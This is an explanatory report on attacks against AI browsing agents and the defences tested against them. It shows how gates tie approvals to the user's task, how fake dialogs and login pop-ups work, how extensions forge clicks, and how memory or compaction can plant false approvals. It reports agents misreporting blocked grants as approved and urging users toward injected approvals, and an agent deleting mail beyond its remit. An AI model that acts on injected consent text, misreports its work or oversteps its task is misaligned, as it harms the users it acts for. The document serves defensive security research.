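The agents ran on browser-use, an open-source framework, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. The server recorded each completed approval or registration, so the results don't depend on what the agent reported. With no defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs, 53 of them consent approvals and 20 webhook registrations. In all 53 consent runs, the screen showed a scope identifier containing the word "privileged". In 10 of them, the page also included an instruction to review the details before approving.

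When Hossen replaced the note with harmless text, none of 92 runs sent a request, which suggests that the note caused the approvals. This control is weaker for consent than for webhooks, because the page in the 72 harmless consent runs had no link to the consent screen, while the page in the 20 harmless webhook runs kept its link to the settings page. The consent runs therefore can't show whether an agent that reached the consent screen by itself would press the button.

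The perfect score also comes from repeated runs with one note per scenario. In a smaller test on a different version of the consent pages, the older GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. With a less direct note in small print, Haiku 4.5 approved in 4 of 10 and GPT-5.4 in none. Some real services ask the user to sign in again before approving sensitive access, but the test service never did. The result is strong evidence that a consent screen alone may not stop an agent, but it doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed elsewhere.

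### Telling the model the rule

Hossen told Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize a grant, but 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. The instruction probably had some effect, since the same model had approved access in all 45 of its undefended consent runs, but far too little to rely on. It may also have interfered with legitimate grants, because the agent failed to complete the grant in 1 of 10 runs where the user had asked for it.

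The same instruction appeared much more effective on another version of the pages, where only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded. In that version, the web addresses named the parties' roles, and the consent screen used the term "OAuth consent", which matched the instruction's wording. The markup also flagged the note as untrusted, which real attackers are unlikely to do.

If the page version made no difference, a gap as large as 7 against 1 would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But the two versions differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show which cue the model relied on. In a test of only the labelled pages, the instruction would have appeared to stop nine attacks in ten.

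Hossen therefore recommends testing such defences on pages without these labels and counting both the requests the agent sends and the actions that complete. The tests should include one task that authorizes the action and another that differs from the page in a single field. Otherwise, a defence that blocks everything gets the same perfect score as one that can tell the cases apart.

### Comparing the request with the task

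Hossen's own defence takes the decision away from the model. It relies on a *task envelope*, the set of grants or registrations named in the user's task, which is fixed before the agent reads any page. The check happens at the service that would carry out the action.

1. Software works out the envelope from the user's task alone, or the application supplies it in structured form. A request for a summary names no grant, so its envelope is empty.
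2. The service receives the envelope before the agent starts. Nothing the agent reads later can change it.
3. The agent works as usual, with no mention of the gate in its prompt.
4. When the agent submits an approval, the service looks up the client and account in its own record of the pending request. It also checks that the submitted scope is the one it displayed. For a webhook, it takes the submitted address.
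5. The service completes the action only if the envelope contains those values, and otherwise refuses it, however often the agent retries.

The user's original request thus serves as the approval, but only for what it names.

One of Hossen's tests shows why every field matters. The user's task authorized a client called Billing Export Helper to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to a different account, Billing Workspace.

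| Field | User's task | Pending request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Billing Export Helper | Billing Export Helper | Match |
| Account | Billing Workspace Archive | Billing Workspace | No match: the service refuses |
| Scope | No value to compare | The scope the service displayed | Checked only against the service's own record |

Haiku 4.5 submitted the approval for the wrong account in all five runs, and the gate rejected it every time. The gate would have let it through if the envelope had named only the client. GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and submitted nothing in eight runs, so some models can make this comparison themselves, at least when the names are this easy to compare.

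The scope is the weak point in the table. An OAuth client chooses the scope it asks for, so even an application the user named could request far more access than the user intended. Hossen acknowledges that an envelope in a real product would have to name the scope too.

In the main experiment, the agents sent the unauthorized request in all 70 attack runs with the gate. They often tried again after a refusal, and the service refused all 103 requests. In 73 other runs, the task named the action, and the gate allowed it each time.

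The 70 refusals are weak evidence that the gate can tell what to allow from what to refuse, because both attack tasks had an empty envelope, which admits nothing. The runs do show that the protection didn't depend on the model resisting the note, since the agents followed it every time. The wrong-account runs are better evidence that the gate can discriminate, but there were only five, all involving the same pair of accounts.

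### What the gate needs in practice

Hossen's software for reading the task recognizes two fixed forms of request and returns an empty envelope for anything else. Real users phrase their requests in many ways, so a product would need more flexible software, which would sometimes block actions the user wanted and sometimes allow actions the user didn't want.

Even if the software works perfectly, a vague task can make the gate refuse a legitimate address. If the user asks the agent to complete the pending setup in a guide, for example, the task contains no webhook address, so the gate refuses every address until the user restates the task with the right one in it. Hossen didn't measure how often this would happen, because every address in the test guides belonged to the attacker.

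The same trade-off would arise with the printer's invoice. A gate that checked only the firm's name and the amount would miss a changed account number, but an envelope that required the account number would also block the genuine payment, because the user never specified it. The user would have to enter the number when assigning the task or confirm it later when prompted at the gate.

The service also has to detect that an agent is driving the session and receive the envelope through a channel that page text can't influence. A company that runs agents against its own applications can arrange this because it controls both the agents and the service, but an unrelated website can't do it alone. For webhooks, the agent's browser or a proxy could make the comparison instead, because the outgoing request contains the full address. A consent approval is harder to check from outside the service,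 which holds the details of the pending request. The gate covers only the pages where a service installs it, so an attacker may look for another page that grants similar access.

The gate blocked 53 consent attacks, but in 49 of them the agent still told the user, in its final report, to approve the access review as a next step. In two others, the agent wrongly reported that the access had been approved. None of the reports included a warning that the note's request was outside the task.

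A user who follows this advice will press the button, and the service will receive a real click from the account holder. This is consent phishing again, except that the lure comes from the user's own assistant. Hossen recommends that products show the service's decision to the user directly and treat the agent's report as text that may contain page content. Clearer refusals may also help. The consent page displayed only a message that the review could not be completed. The webhook page displayed a message that the address could not be added, and in that case the agent always correctly reported that the registration had failed.

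### Limiting what the agent carries between sites

Another approach is to control what information an agent carries from one site to another. Wang and colleagues tested this on pages imitating ten kinds of private site, such as banks and email accounts, and five kinds of site where a leak could do harm, such as Reddit and GitHub. In the main tests, the agent handled private information on one page, then visited a second page containing an attacker's text. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked the targeted information in 3% to 100% of runs under handwritten attacks, depending on the pair of sites.

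Leaks without an attacker were more limited. They occurred when one page displayed another inside a frame and the user asked the agent to summarize everything it saw and write the summary on the outer page. In this setup, BrowserOS copied the framed site's data every time. Wang and colleagues saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no attack text.

The proposed defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, a model identifies the earlier material it came from and copies over the labels. Before the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with that page's origin. If they differ, it pauses and prompts the user to approve or deny the transfer.

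SOPGuard reduced the leak rate in the benchmark to zero, with no measurable loss in the agent's ability to complete tasks. Runs took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. The labelling can also be wrong. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 closely matched human labels with up to ten origins involved, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. An attacker can also target the labelling model, although Wang and colleagues' attempts raised the leak rate only slightly.

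SOPGuard would probably have caught only one of Hossen's two attacks. In the webhook scenario, the agent reads an address on one origin and types it into a form on another, which should trigger a warning. In the consent scenario, the agent follows a link and presses a button without entering any text, so SOPGuard has nothing to compare, even though a page on another origin led the agent to press the button.

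The printer's account number would also trigger a warning, whether or not the invoice was genuine. SOPGuard's pop-up shows only the two origins, which again doesn't establish whose account it is. Hossen's gate blocks anything not named in the task, while SOPGuard leaves the decision to the user, so it also needs a trusted interface for the pop-up.

Another approach is to detect hostile pages. In these tests, the detector WARD missed at most 2% of the pages containing attacks but flagged between 26% and 47% of clean pages from real sites, far more than its developers' own results suggested.

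Browser makers have not settled on an approach. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven agentic browsers and found wide differences in how their agents could interact with web pages. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Firefox's AI Mode was the least risky and also had the most limited capabilities.

### Can a website ask for the person?

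A website could avoid much of this if it could require the account holder, not an agent, to answer its consent screen, but no web standard provides a way to do this yet. *Web User Agents* (2026), a draft from the web's main standards body, W3C, counts AI systems that act on websites for a user as user agents, the category that includes browsers. It requires them to tell the user clearly about their automatic actions and the consequences, but it gives websites no way to require the user to respond in person.

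The most relevant proposal is WebMCP, which lets a website offer an agent specific functions, such as booking a flight, so that the agent doesn't have to navigate the page. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is a draft that is not on W3C's standards track, though Google (2026) has opened a trial of it from Chrome 149. A site can mark a function as consequential so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm, as Google (2026) recommends for travel bookings and money transfers. The mark is only a hint, so the site has no guarantee that the agent or browser will ask.

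WebMCP can also turn ordinary forms into functions for agents. According to Google's *Declarative API* documentation, the user must then press Submit personally unless the site allows automatic submission. The browser also sets a flag when an agent triggers the form. A service could use such a flag to decide when to apply Hossen's gate, but a missing flag wouldn't prove that a person submitted the form. At W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* on 11 June 2026, Dominic Farolino pointed out that the browser can't always detect when an agent is controlling it.

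At the same meeting, the group agreed to start specifying a new way for a function to request the user's input, in a mode where the page itself collects the answer. This may suit a site that needs a missing detail, but an agent that can operate the page might also be able to answer in the user's place. W3C's architecture, privacy and security reviewers had not yet responded to WebMCP by the time of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) of 20 August.

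Some people object to the idea itself. At a discussion of W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), one participant warned against a signal that would let sites ask for the user, apparently because sites would abuse it. Apple's Safari team, in a statement quoted by Cloud Four, objects because it regards an agent as a kind of assistive technology that a site "should not single" out for different treatment. This objection is serious because a rule that shuts out agents could also shut out people who need software to operate a page for them.

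Sites can try to recognize agents without help from the browser, but this is unreliable. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that browser characteristics were of limited use for telling visitors apart when several agents shared them. Cloudflare and several partners are developing tokens called PACT, announced in June 2026, that would let a site check for human involvement without learning who the person is. TechSpot reports that a token could mean either that a human is involved or that an agent is acting for one. A token would therefore not establish that the account holder had approved a particular grant.

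For now, a service that needs the account holder's own approval has to require something the agent can't supply from the browser session, such as a signature the user authorizes with a fingerprint on a separate device.

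## Telling real confirmations from fake dialogs, pages and clicks

The consent screens in Hossen's tests were genuine, though no user read them. Other attacks use fakes. A web page can show the agent a dialog that no service issued, an extension can show the user a copy of the assistant's panel, and a script can send the gate a fake user click. Because these fakes have different targets, a check that stops one may not stop the others.

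### Pop-ups and login pages shown to the agent

Early agents often clicked pop-ups that most people have learned to ignore. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2025) tested agents built on five models from 2024, adding pop-ups to 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and their task success rate fell by 47%. The clicks had no effect in the test, so distraction alone caused the drop. Instructing the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference, perhaps because they couldn't tell a pop-up from the rest of the screen.

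These pop-ups had an unrealistic advantage because each displayed a summary of the user's request. When a model had to guess the request from the screen instead, the click rate fell from 62–93% to 8–54%, depending on the type of agent.

In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who controls a page but doesn't know the user's task, the model or the agent software. They cloned 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each that presented signing in as required to continue. Each pop-up had a close button and a login button. The login button led to a form, controlled by the researchers, that asked for private details.

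Guo and colleagues gave the agents 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, along with invented personal data as background. They ran the tasks on the browser-use framework with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agents opened the false login page in 93% of tasks and entered the data in 86%. With GPT-4o, the average across three differently designed agents was 79%, with results from 68% to 89%. With each of the four models, the agent entered data on every page at least once within nine attempts.

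GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked less often than Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but apparently not because they were more suspicious. They opened the login page nearly as readily, then left the form incomplete, stopped early or returned to the original task, while the other two usually completed the login. Guo and colleagues suggest that being good at completing tasks can make this attack worse, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be safer here. The study doesn't cover newer models, which may be better at recognising an unnecessary login.

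The agent doesn't check whether the user's task needs a login. Guo and colleagues tried defences in the task instructions, in the agent's system prompt and in a layer that supervised its actions, all of which reduced the leaks but didn't end them. Keeping the credentials away from the model is more dependable. In August, 1Password (2026) introduced a way for Claude to sign in to websites without seeing the login. The user approves each request, and the password manager fills in the login. A password manager also helps users spot a fake page. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* advises users to suspect phishing if their password manager doesn't recognise a site and offers no login for it.

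This protects passwords but not everything LoginTrap collected. If the user's address or date of birth is in the task description, the agent can type it into any form. The gate therefore has to require approval before the agent submits personal data to a new site, and show the user the site's real web address in the approval request.

### Notices that something has already happened

A page can also display a message that a step is complete. If the printer's invoice page displays a notice that the user has approved the payment, the notice is injected consent in the form of a dialog, and the gate can ignore it and check its own record.

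A notice about the payment itself is harder to dismiss, because the agent needs to know whether the payment went through. A false success notice could hide the fact that the printer was never paid, and a false failure notice could be more expensive, since the agent might pay again.

Ordinary software should therefore get the outcome from the service's records. After a payment is submitted, it can query the bank for the transaction and compare the payee and amount with what the user approved. If the bank offers no suitable interface, the software can open the payment list at the bank's known address. This is weaker but still better than trusting whichever page the agent is on. If the record is unavailable, the gate should treat the outcome as unknown and block a second attempt until someone has checked.

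### Copies of the assistant's own panel

Kaspersky describes a demonstration against two AI browsers, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, in which a malicious extension displayed a copy of the assistant's sidebar inside the web page. The copy seemed to work normally because it passed the user's questions to a real language model and usually showed the real answers. It altered only the answers the attacker cared about. In the examples, the altered answers led the user to a fake cryptocurrency exchange, an application that requested access to the user's Google account, and a harmful command. The extension needed permission to store data and to read and change data on all sites, which Kaspersky calls quite standard. Kaspersky describes the attack as theoretical so far.

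In these examples, the users made the harmful decisions themselves after receiving false information, so nobody forged an approval. A copied approval box is closer to forgery. Suppose the extension draws a box in the page with a button to approve paying the printer 120 euros, and the user clicks it. The click goes to the extension, which still has to get an answer to the gate. If the gate accepts answers only from its own panel, clicking the copied button doesn't approve the payment.

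A copied approval box is more dangerous if it asks for a PIN or a one-time code, because the extension can enter the code in the real one. Adding a typed code to strengthen an approval may therefore make a copied box more useful to an attacker.

The defence is a trusted interface. Whether a panel qualifies depends on which code can draw in that part of the window.

| Part of the window | Who can draw there | Use for approvals |
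|---|---|---|
| Page area, including any dialog inside it | The page, and any extension with access to the site | None: every dialog here could be a copy |
| An extension's own panel | That extension | Good against pages and other extensions' scripts, if the panel accepts no answers from outside |
| A browser panel that loads the vendor's web page | The vendor, and any extension that can alter that page | Doubtful, although it looks like part of the browser |
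| The browser's own dialogs and toolbar | The browser | The best place within the window |

An extension's panel is safer than the page because it runs in a separate process with its own origin, so scripts in the page, including those added by other extensions, can't reach it. But any extension can offer a panel, so the user still has to check whose panel is open.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) illustrates the third row of the table. It describes research by the company Forever Security on assistants in five products. Each assistant accepted commands from one trusted web page, which for Chrome was gemini.google.com. An extension with two common permissions could insert its own code into that page. It could then control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's Chrome extension, while in Chrome it could read local files and turn on the camera. Google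 fixed its flaw in January 2026 and Microsoft in July. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on the other three products.

A trusted interface protects the approval gate better than it protects the user, who may be too hurried to notice that a dialog is a copy inside the page. Browser makers can help by letting the genuine dialog overlap the toolbar, where a page can't draw.

### Clicks and messages that software produces

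When a person clicks on a page, the browser sends the page's scripts an event with a flag called *isTrusted* set to true. A script can also create a click, but the browser sets that click's flag to false, and the script can't change it. Code that treats a click as the user's decision should reject any click whose flag is false.

That check takes one line of code and rejects clicks faked by scripts that other extensions add to the page. It doesn't distinguish the user from the many agents that operate the browser through its debugging interface, because their clicks carry the same flag as a person's. Clicks obtained by clickjacking also pass, because the flag doesn't record what the user saw.

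Similarly, when a web page sends a message to an extension, the browser attaches the page's origin, which identifies the site but not the script that sent the message. A page on claude.ai may be running Anthropic's scripts, third-party scripts that the site includes, and scripts that other extensions have added. All their messages arrive with the same origin.

Each of the 2026 flaws in Anthropic's Chrome extension resulted from one of these two mistakes. The flaw reported in March let any website insert prompts because the extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) reports that one of those subdomains hosted a vulnerable component from another company. The flaw that LayerX reported in May and named ClaudeBleed arose because the extension trusted the claude.ai origin itself. In July, The Hacker News reported Manifold Security's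 finding that a scripted click could start any of nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's mail, documents or calendar.

Anthropic fixed the March flaw in version 1.0.41. After the May report, it added the side-panel approvals and limited outside callers to the preset tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says this limit restricted which tasks could be requested but not who could request them. In the default mode, a task started by a forged click still had to wait for approval in the side panel.

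It is less clear whether Anthropic has fixed the scripted click. Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's report within a day and closed it as part of the ClaudeBleed problem, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It later marked its internal report as resolved. When The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 in July, the code still didn't check the flag. Borah wrote in September that the March and May flaws were closed, but did not discuss the scripted click. Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* lists version 1.0.105, updated on 4 November. The July result may no longer hold for that version, so an auditor would need to test the one installed.

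Weizman's November report, *ThisBash Escape*, shows what can happen when the approval box is in the web page instead. Dispatch is a feature for sending tasks from another device to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, so a script from an extension could send a task as the user. The script could also press the approval buttons, which appeared on the same page. Claude held off installing an unfamiliar software package until the script, posing as the user, reassured it. The package only opened the calculator, but it could have done anything Claude's permissions allowed.

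According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May and closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had already found. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month. In early November the researchers said that the flaw still worked, and the help page said that existing users could keep using the feature for now. The researchers report no real attacks. They say that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but they haven't yet published a test.

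In both July and November, the attacker started with a script running on claude.ai. The script could answer the approval request in the page, but its scripted click could not approve the one in the side panel. An auditor may therefore do better to ask first where the approval button is, rather than how suspicious the model is. Putting the button in the side panel isn't sufficient, however, since LayerX had got around it by starting the agent in a mode that never asked for approval.

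### Checking the sender against the browser's record

*Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, considers an attacker who has exploited a browser flaw to run their own code in the process that renders the attacker's page. By their count, researchers disclosed at least one Chrome flaw this severe every two months on average from 2023 to 2025. The browser is supposed to contain the damage by keeping that process away from other sites and from the agent.

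Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions and found all nine vulnerable. In each, the user types a request into a panel, which sends it to a background component as an internal message. A compromised page process could send a message of the same form, and the background component accepted it as the user's request. The agent then acted on other sites in the user's name, which process separation should have prevented.

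The proposed defence is to accept a request only if the browser's own record shows that it came from the assistant's panel. The background component compares the sender's origin and full address in that record with the expected values. A compromised page can't falsify the origin because the browser's main process fills it in from its own list of which process belongs to which site.

This is also an origin check, but it succeeds where the check for claude.ai failed, because other extensions can add scripts to claude.ai but not to another extension's panel. Lee and colleagues designed the check for requests, and a gate could apply the same comparison to the message that carries the user's approval.

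A product can lose this protection when its design changes. After Lee and colleagues reported their findings, BrowserOS moved request handling to a small server on the user's computer, which the panel contacts with ordinary web requests. The researchers confirmed that an attacker's page could send the server a forged request without exploiting a browser flaw. The change made the attack easier, so the sender check belongs in the tests developers run for each release.

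### A card built from the pending action

Even if a gate verifies that an answer came from its own panel, the panel may have misdescribed the action. Many confirmation dialogs describe an action by the label on its button, which the page controls. LayerX exploited this in its attack on Claude's extension by renaming a sharing button on the page, and the agent pressed it as if it did something harmless.

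*The Verifiable Action Card* takes the description from the action instead. Its procedure has five steps:

1. When the agent is about to act, software outside the model checks whether the action would commit the user to something. It looks for signs such as a form submission or the keyboard shortcut that sends an email, and it ignores the button's label.
2. The software reads the real details from the form, including fields hidden from view. It collects the destination site, the recipient, the amount and any file to upload.
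3. It compares these details with the user's request. It marks the action as high risk if the user never named the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information.
4. The browser shows the details on a card in its own interface, where the page can't restyle or cover them. Refusal is the default, and the button for it is the most prominent.
5. After approval, the software inspects the request as it leaves the browser. If the recipient or the amount differs from what the user approved, it stops the request and shows the card again.

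For the fraudulent invoice, the card would show 1,200 euros and the attacker's account, whatever the text on the bank form's button. If a script on the page changed the account after the user approved the payment to the printer, the last step would detect the change.

The evaluation used 24 test pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. The attacks included hidden recipients, inflated amounts, misleading buttons and a payee that changed after approval. The table draws on 293 trials with five models. These trials include a fourth condition, not shown in the table, that used the card without labels marking page text for the model. Attacks failed in that condition too.

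| Confirmation step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Description taken from the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

An ordinary confirmation thus did very little to stop attacks, while the card stopped them all and barely reduced the number of completed tasks. Without any confirmation, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, though the 100% comes from a model with only seven trials in the comparison. Only gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the five models, ran the full set of pages, so most of the evidence concerns them.

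The test used a simulated approver with fixed rules instead of people. When it saw the page's label, it refused only if the label contained an alarming word, such as "transfer", that was missing from the user's request. When it saw the card, it refused everything marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the software marked the attacks correctly whenever an agent attempted them, but not that a person would read the warning and refuse. People who approve most prompts out of habit might well approve these too.

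The card also never blocked a legitimate task, but the choice of tasks made this easier. The legitimate pages either involved no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. The printer's genuine invoice involves an outside recipient whose account number the user never mentioned. Under the published rules, the card would mark the genuine payment as high risk, just like the fraudulent one, and the simulated approver would refuse both.

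Two parts of the procedure deserve a closer look in an audit. The first step looks mostly for signs of traditional web forms, but on many modern sites the user clicks an element outside any form and a script sends the request. Such an action might not trigger the card. The final comparison covers the recipient and the amount, which suits a payment but would miss a change to the body of an email. Comparing a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, would cover every field.

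The design also assumes that the attacker controls only page content. A compromised page process, like the one in Lee and colleagues' study, could return false values when the software reads the form. The request still has to leave through the browser's main process, so builders who expect such a compromise should run the final comparison there.

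## Protecting approvals kept in memory, history and run state

A gate can check every click correctly and still accept a forged approval if it reads that approval from storage. Agents store approvals because a task may have to wait hours for the user's answer, and few people want to answer the same question every month. If the printer sends regular invoices, the user's first approval may leave traces in five places, and an attacker who can write to one of them can forge an approval without faking a click.

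| Where | Who can write there | How a false entry would show |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose page, email or post it reads | The gate has no matching approval, or the entry dates from a session in which the agent was reading someone else's text |
| Conversation history | The user, the agent, the software that shortens long conversations, and any program that can edit the saved file | A message marked as the user's has no matching input event |
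| "Always allow" settings | The user, through a dialog, and any program that can edit the settings file | No dialog event matches the setting, or the action goes beyond what the user saw when creating it |
| Run state | The agent's framework, anyone allowed to resume the task, and anyone who can edit the database or restore a backup | The stored action differs from the one on the user's screen, or one approval has two payments |
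| Token in the model's context | The service that issues it, though anything that reads the context can copy it | The token turns up twice, or with a different action |

These signs are visible only if the gate also keeps a log that the attacker can't edit.

### Why a memory can't approve a payment

An agent's long-term memory might contain the line "the user approves transfers to this payee". The line may well come from a real decision, but it leaves out the account, the amount and the date, and the user may have changed their mind since. A model also wrote it in its own words, from whatever it had just read. The gate requires a decision about the current payment, so evidence about earlier decisions is not enough.

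Such lines can be wrong even without an attack. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), one model read a business history in blocks and maintained a memory of it. A second model then received requests and could consult only that memory. A hidden program used the full history to determine what was really allowed. In one case, an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer, then limited the permission to lunches. Later an accounting record, which had no authority over permissions, listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model added refreshments to the permission, and the second ordered them.

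When the first model updated a structured memory block by block, the memory permitted up to 45.4% of the requests that should have failed. The second model, which had no other information about the case, carried out the requests it permitted in 99.0% of trials. With a corrected memory, it carried out 1 of 390. This suggests that a more careful second model wouldn't help much, and swapping in a different one changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than a percentage point. The cases were synthetic and came from purchasing, security and trading, so the rates may not carry over to browsing.

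An agent can also mistake entries in its own log for permission. When Cerruti and colleagues fed lines about the second model's decisions back into the history, the first model created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with 4 when the lines were neutral. A note that the agent once paid the printer could become a standing permission in the same way.

Attempts to clean up the memory had mixed results. Deleting records that cited an unauthorized source cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 93.1% to 53.2%. An instruction to record only permissions from authorized approvers helped in purchasing and trading. In security, it roughly doubled unauthorized actions, from 10.5% to 20.4%, because more updates were malformed and old permissions stayed in place. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three blocks worked best,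 though a misleading message after the last rebuild could corrupt the memory again.

It is simpler to keep approvals out of memory and to treat a remembered one like any other unverified claim of consent.

### Planting false memories

*Memory poisoning* means planting an entry in an agent's memory so that it affects later tasks. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) sorts these attacks partly by who writes the entry. Some attackers need direct access to the memory, but a browsing agent will often write the entry itself after reading a page. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a page that presents skipping two-factor checks as the user's preference. The agent saves this preference and applies it in every later session. In a subtler version, a document tells the agent to save an exemption once the user says yes to something. The user then says yes to an unrelated question, and the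 agent records an approval the user never gave because it doesn't check which question the user was answering.

The planted text doesn't have to be false. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes posts that truthfully report someone else's preference, which the agent then stores as its own user's preference. A filter that looks for lies or disguised senders would miss these posts.

These entries can last for many sessions. In a test by *MemoryDojo* (2026), an email instruction planted in the first session was still in the agent's memory input before session 20, because the memory system, Letta, always supplies that part of its memory. In another test, a search returned 12 harmless facts and 7 linked episodes. The planted text came in through a link, so an auditor who checked only the direct search results would miss it. *MemVenom* (2026) extends the problem to web agents that remember screenshots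 as well as text, and points out that agents use retrieved memories directly to choose their next action.

The evidence is thinner for agentic browsers on the market. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated cross-origin data theft in ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode, in both directions between a page and a frame embedded in it. They did not demonstrate memory poisoning, but they found its preconditions in Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Comet, which all used information from earlier sites in later answers. Comet, for instance, listed seven animals that a fictional Alice liked, gathered from past conversations and pages. A malicious page could presumably have added another animal without any prompt injection, but the researchers did not try this.

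Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reports tests that planted false information, though in the current conversation. After reading a prepared document, the agents claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Neither team tried to plant an approval, but a gate that accepted remembered approvals would be vulnerable to one planted the same way.

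### Summaries stored as the user's words

When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software usually has a model summarize the older part, a step called *compaction*. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the software stored the summary as a message from the user. Anything the summary repeats from a web page is therefore labeled as coming from the user.

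Tests of the consequences used Progent, a tool that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest message. Progent was set to derive a new list for each request. In one test, the user stated the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice gave a different account number as plain data. After compaction reduced the conversation to a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The list derived from the summary allowed payment to the notice's account in 91% of cases when one model derived it and 59% when a newer model did. A list derived from the user's own messages never allowed it. An agent using the summary-based list paid the wrong account in 33 of 80 runs.

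The summarizing models flagged injected instructions in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account. They rarely flagged an account number written as ordinary data, which looks the same whoever wrote it. Since 15 October 2026, OpenAI's Codex reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant. When Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary to list the attacker's payment as the user's pending request, the older version of the reviewer approved 5 of 33 calls and the newer version approved none.

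Compaction can also remove a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an email agent's summary left out its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review. Rules about when to ask for confirmation therefore belong in the gate's settings.

### Page text misread as a record of earlier steps

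An attacker can also forge history without access to the stored conversation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that imitates the format in which software reports trusted facts to the model, such as who wrote a comment or what a tool returned. A language model estimates where a comment ends instead of applying fixed rules as an ordinary parser does, so it may accept a fake boundary even when the punctuation is wrong. The text doesn't need to contain a command, so the agent still treats what it is doing as the user's task.

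The team fooled Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI with a code contribution whose description contained a fake record of the agent fetching harmless code. The agents concluded that they had already examined the contribution and merged the real, malicious code. The team also fooled the browsing agents Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser with a product review that imitated the entry for a button. The fake entry reused the number of the real "Buy Now" button, so the agent pressed the real button. Claude in Chrome did ask the user to confirm, but its message didn't identify the element. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives page elements random identifiers, which the attacker couldn't predict.

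The forged tool history worked on coding agents but wasn't tested on a browsing agent's approvals. A gate that searches the transcript for an earlier approval step would still have the same weakness.

To test the defences, Choi and colleagues ran 108 attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and similar tasks. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same agent without added defences.

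| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks. Random names helped when the agent had to read one particular field, but not when it added up a list containing a fake item. Strict tracking stopped every attack but made the agent much less useful. An approval gate that checks only its own records avoids this trade-off.

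### Who can change a paused action?

Agent frameworks usually save the run state when they pause for approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of these frameworks, replacing the model with a script so that the model's choices wouldn't affect the results. They distinguished two kinds of attacker.

A *resume caller* can call the documented function that continues a paused task. In a typical product, this could be the web service that passes on the user's answer or a colleague with access to the task. A *store writer* can edit the database or file that holds the run state. A weakness that resume callers can exploit is worse, because developers tend to guard the database more closely. A framework passed if neither could change the action after approval, and partly passed if it resisted only the resume caller.

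| Framework | Does the approved action stay fixed? | Can a rollback make one approval run twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes |
| AutoGen, code approval | Yes | No, it asks before every call |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partly: a store writer can change it | Yes |
| LangGraph | No | Yes |
| Agno | No | Yes |
| Pydantic AI | No | Yes |
| CrewAI, tool hook | No, though the gap is minor | No, it asks before every call |

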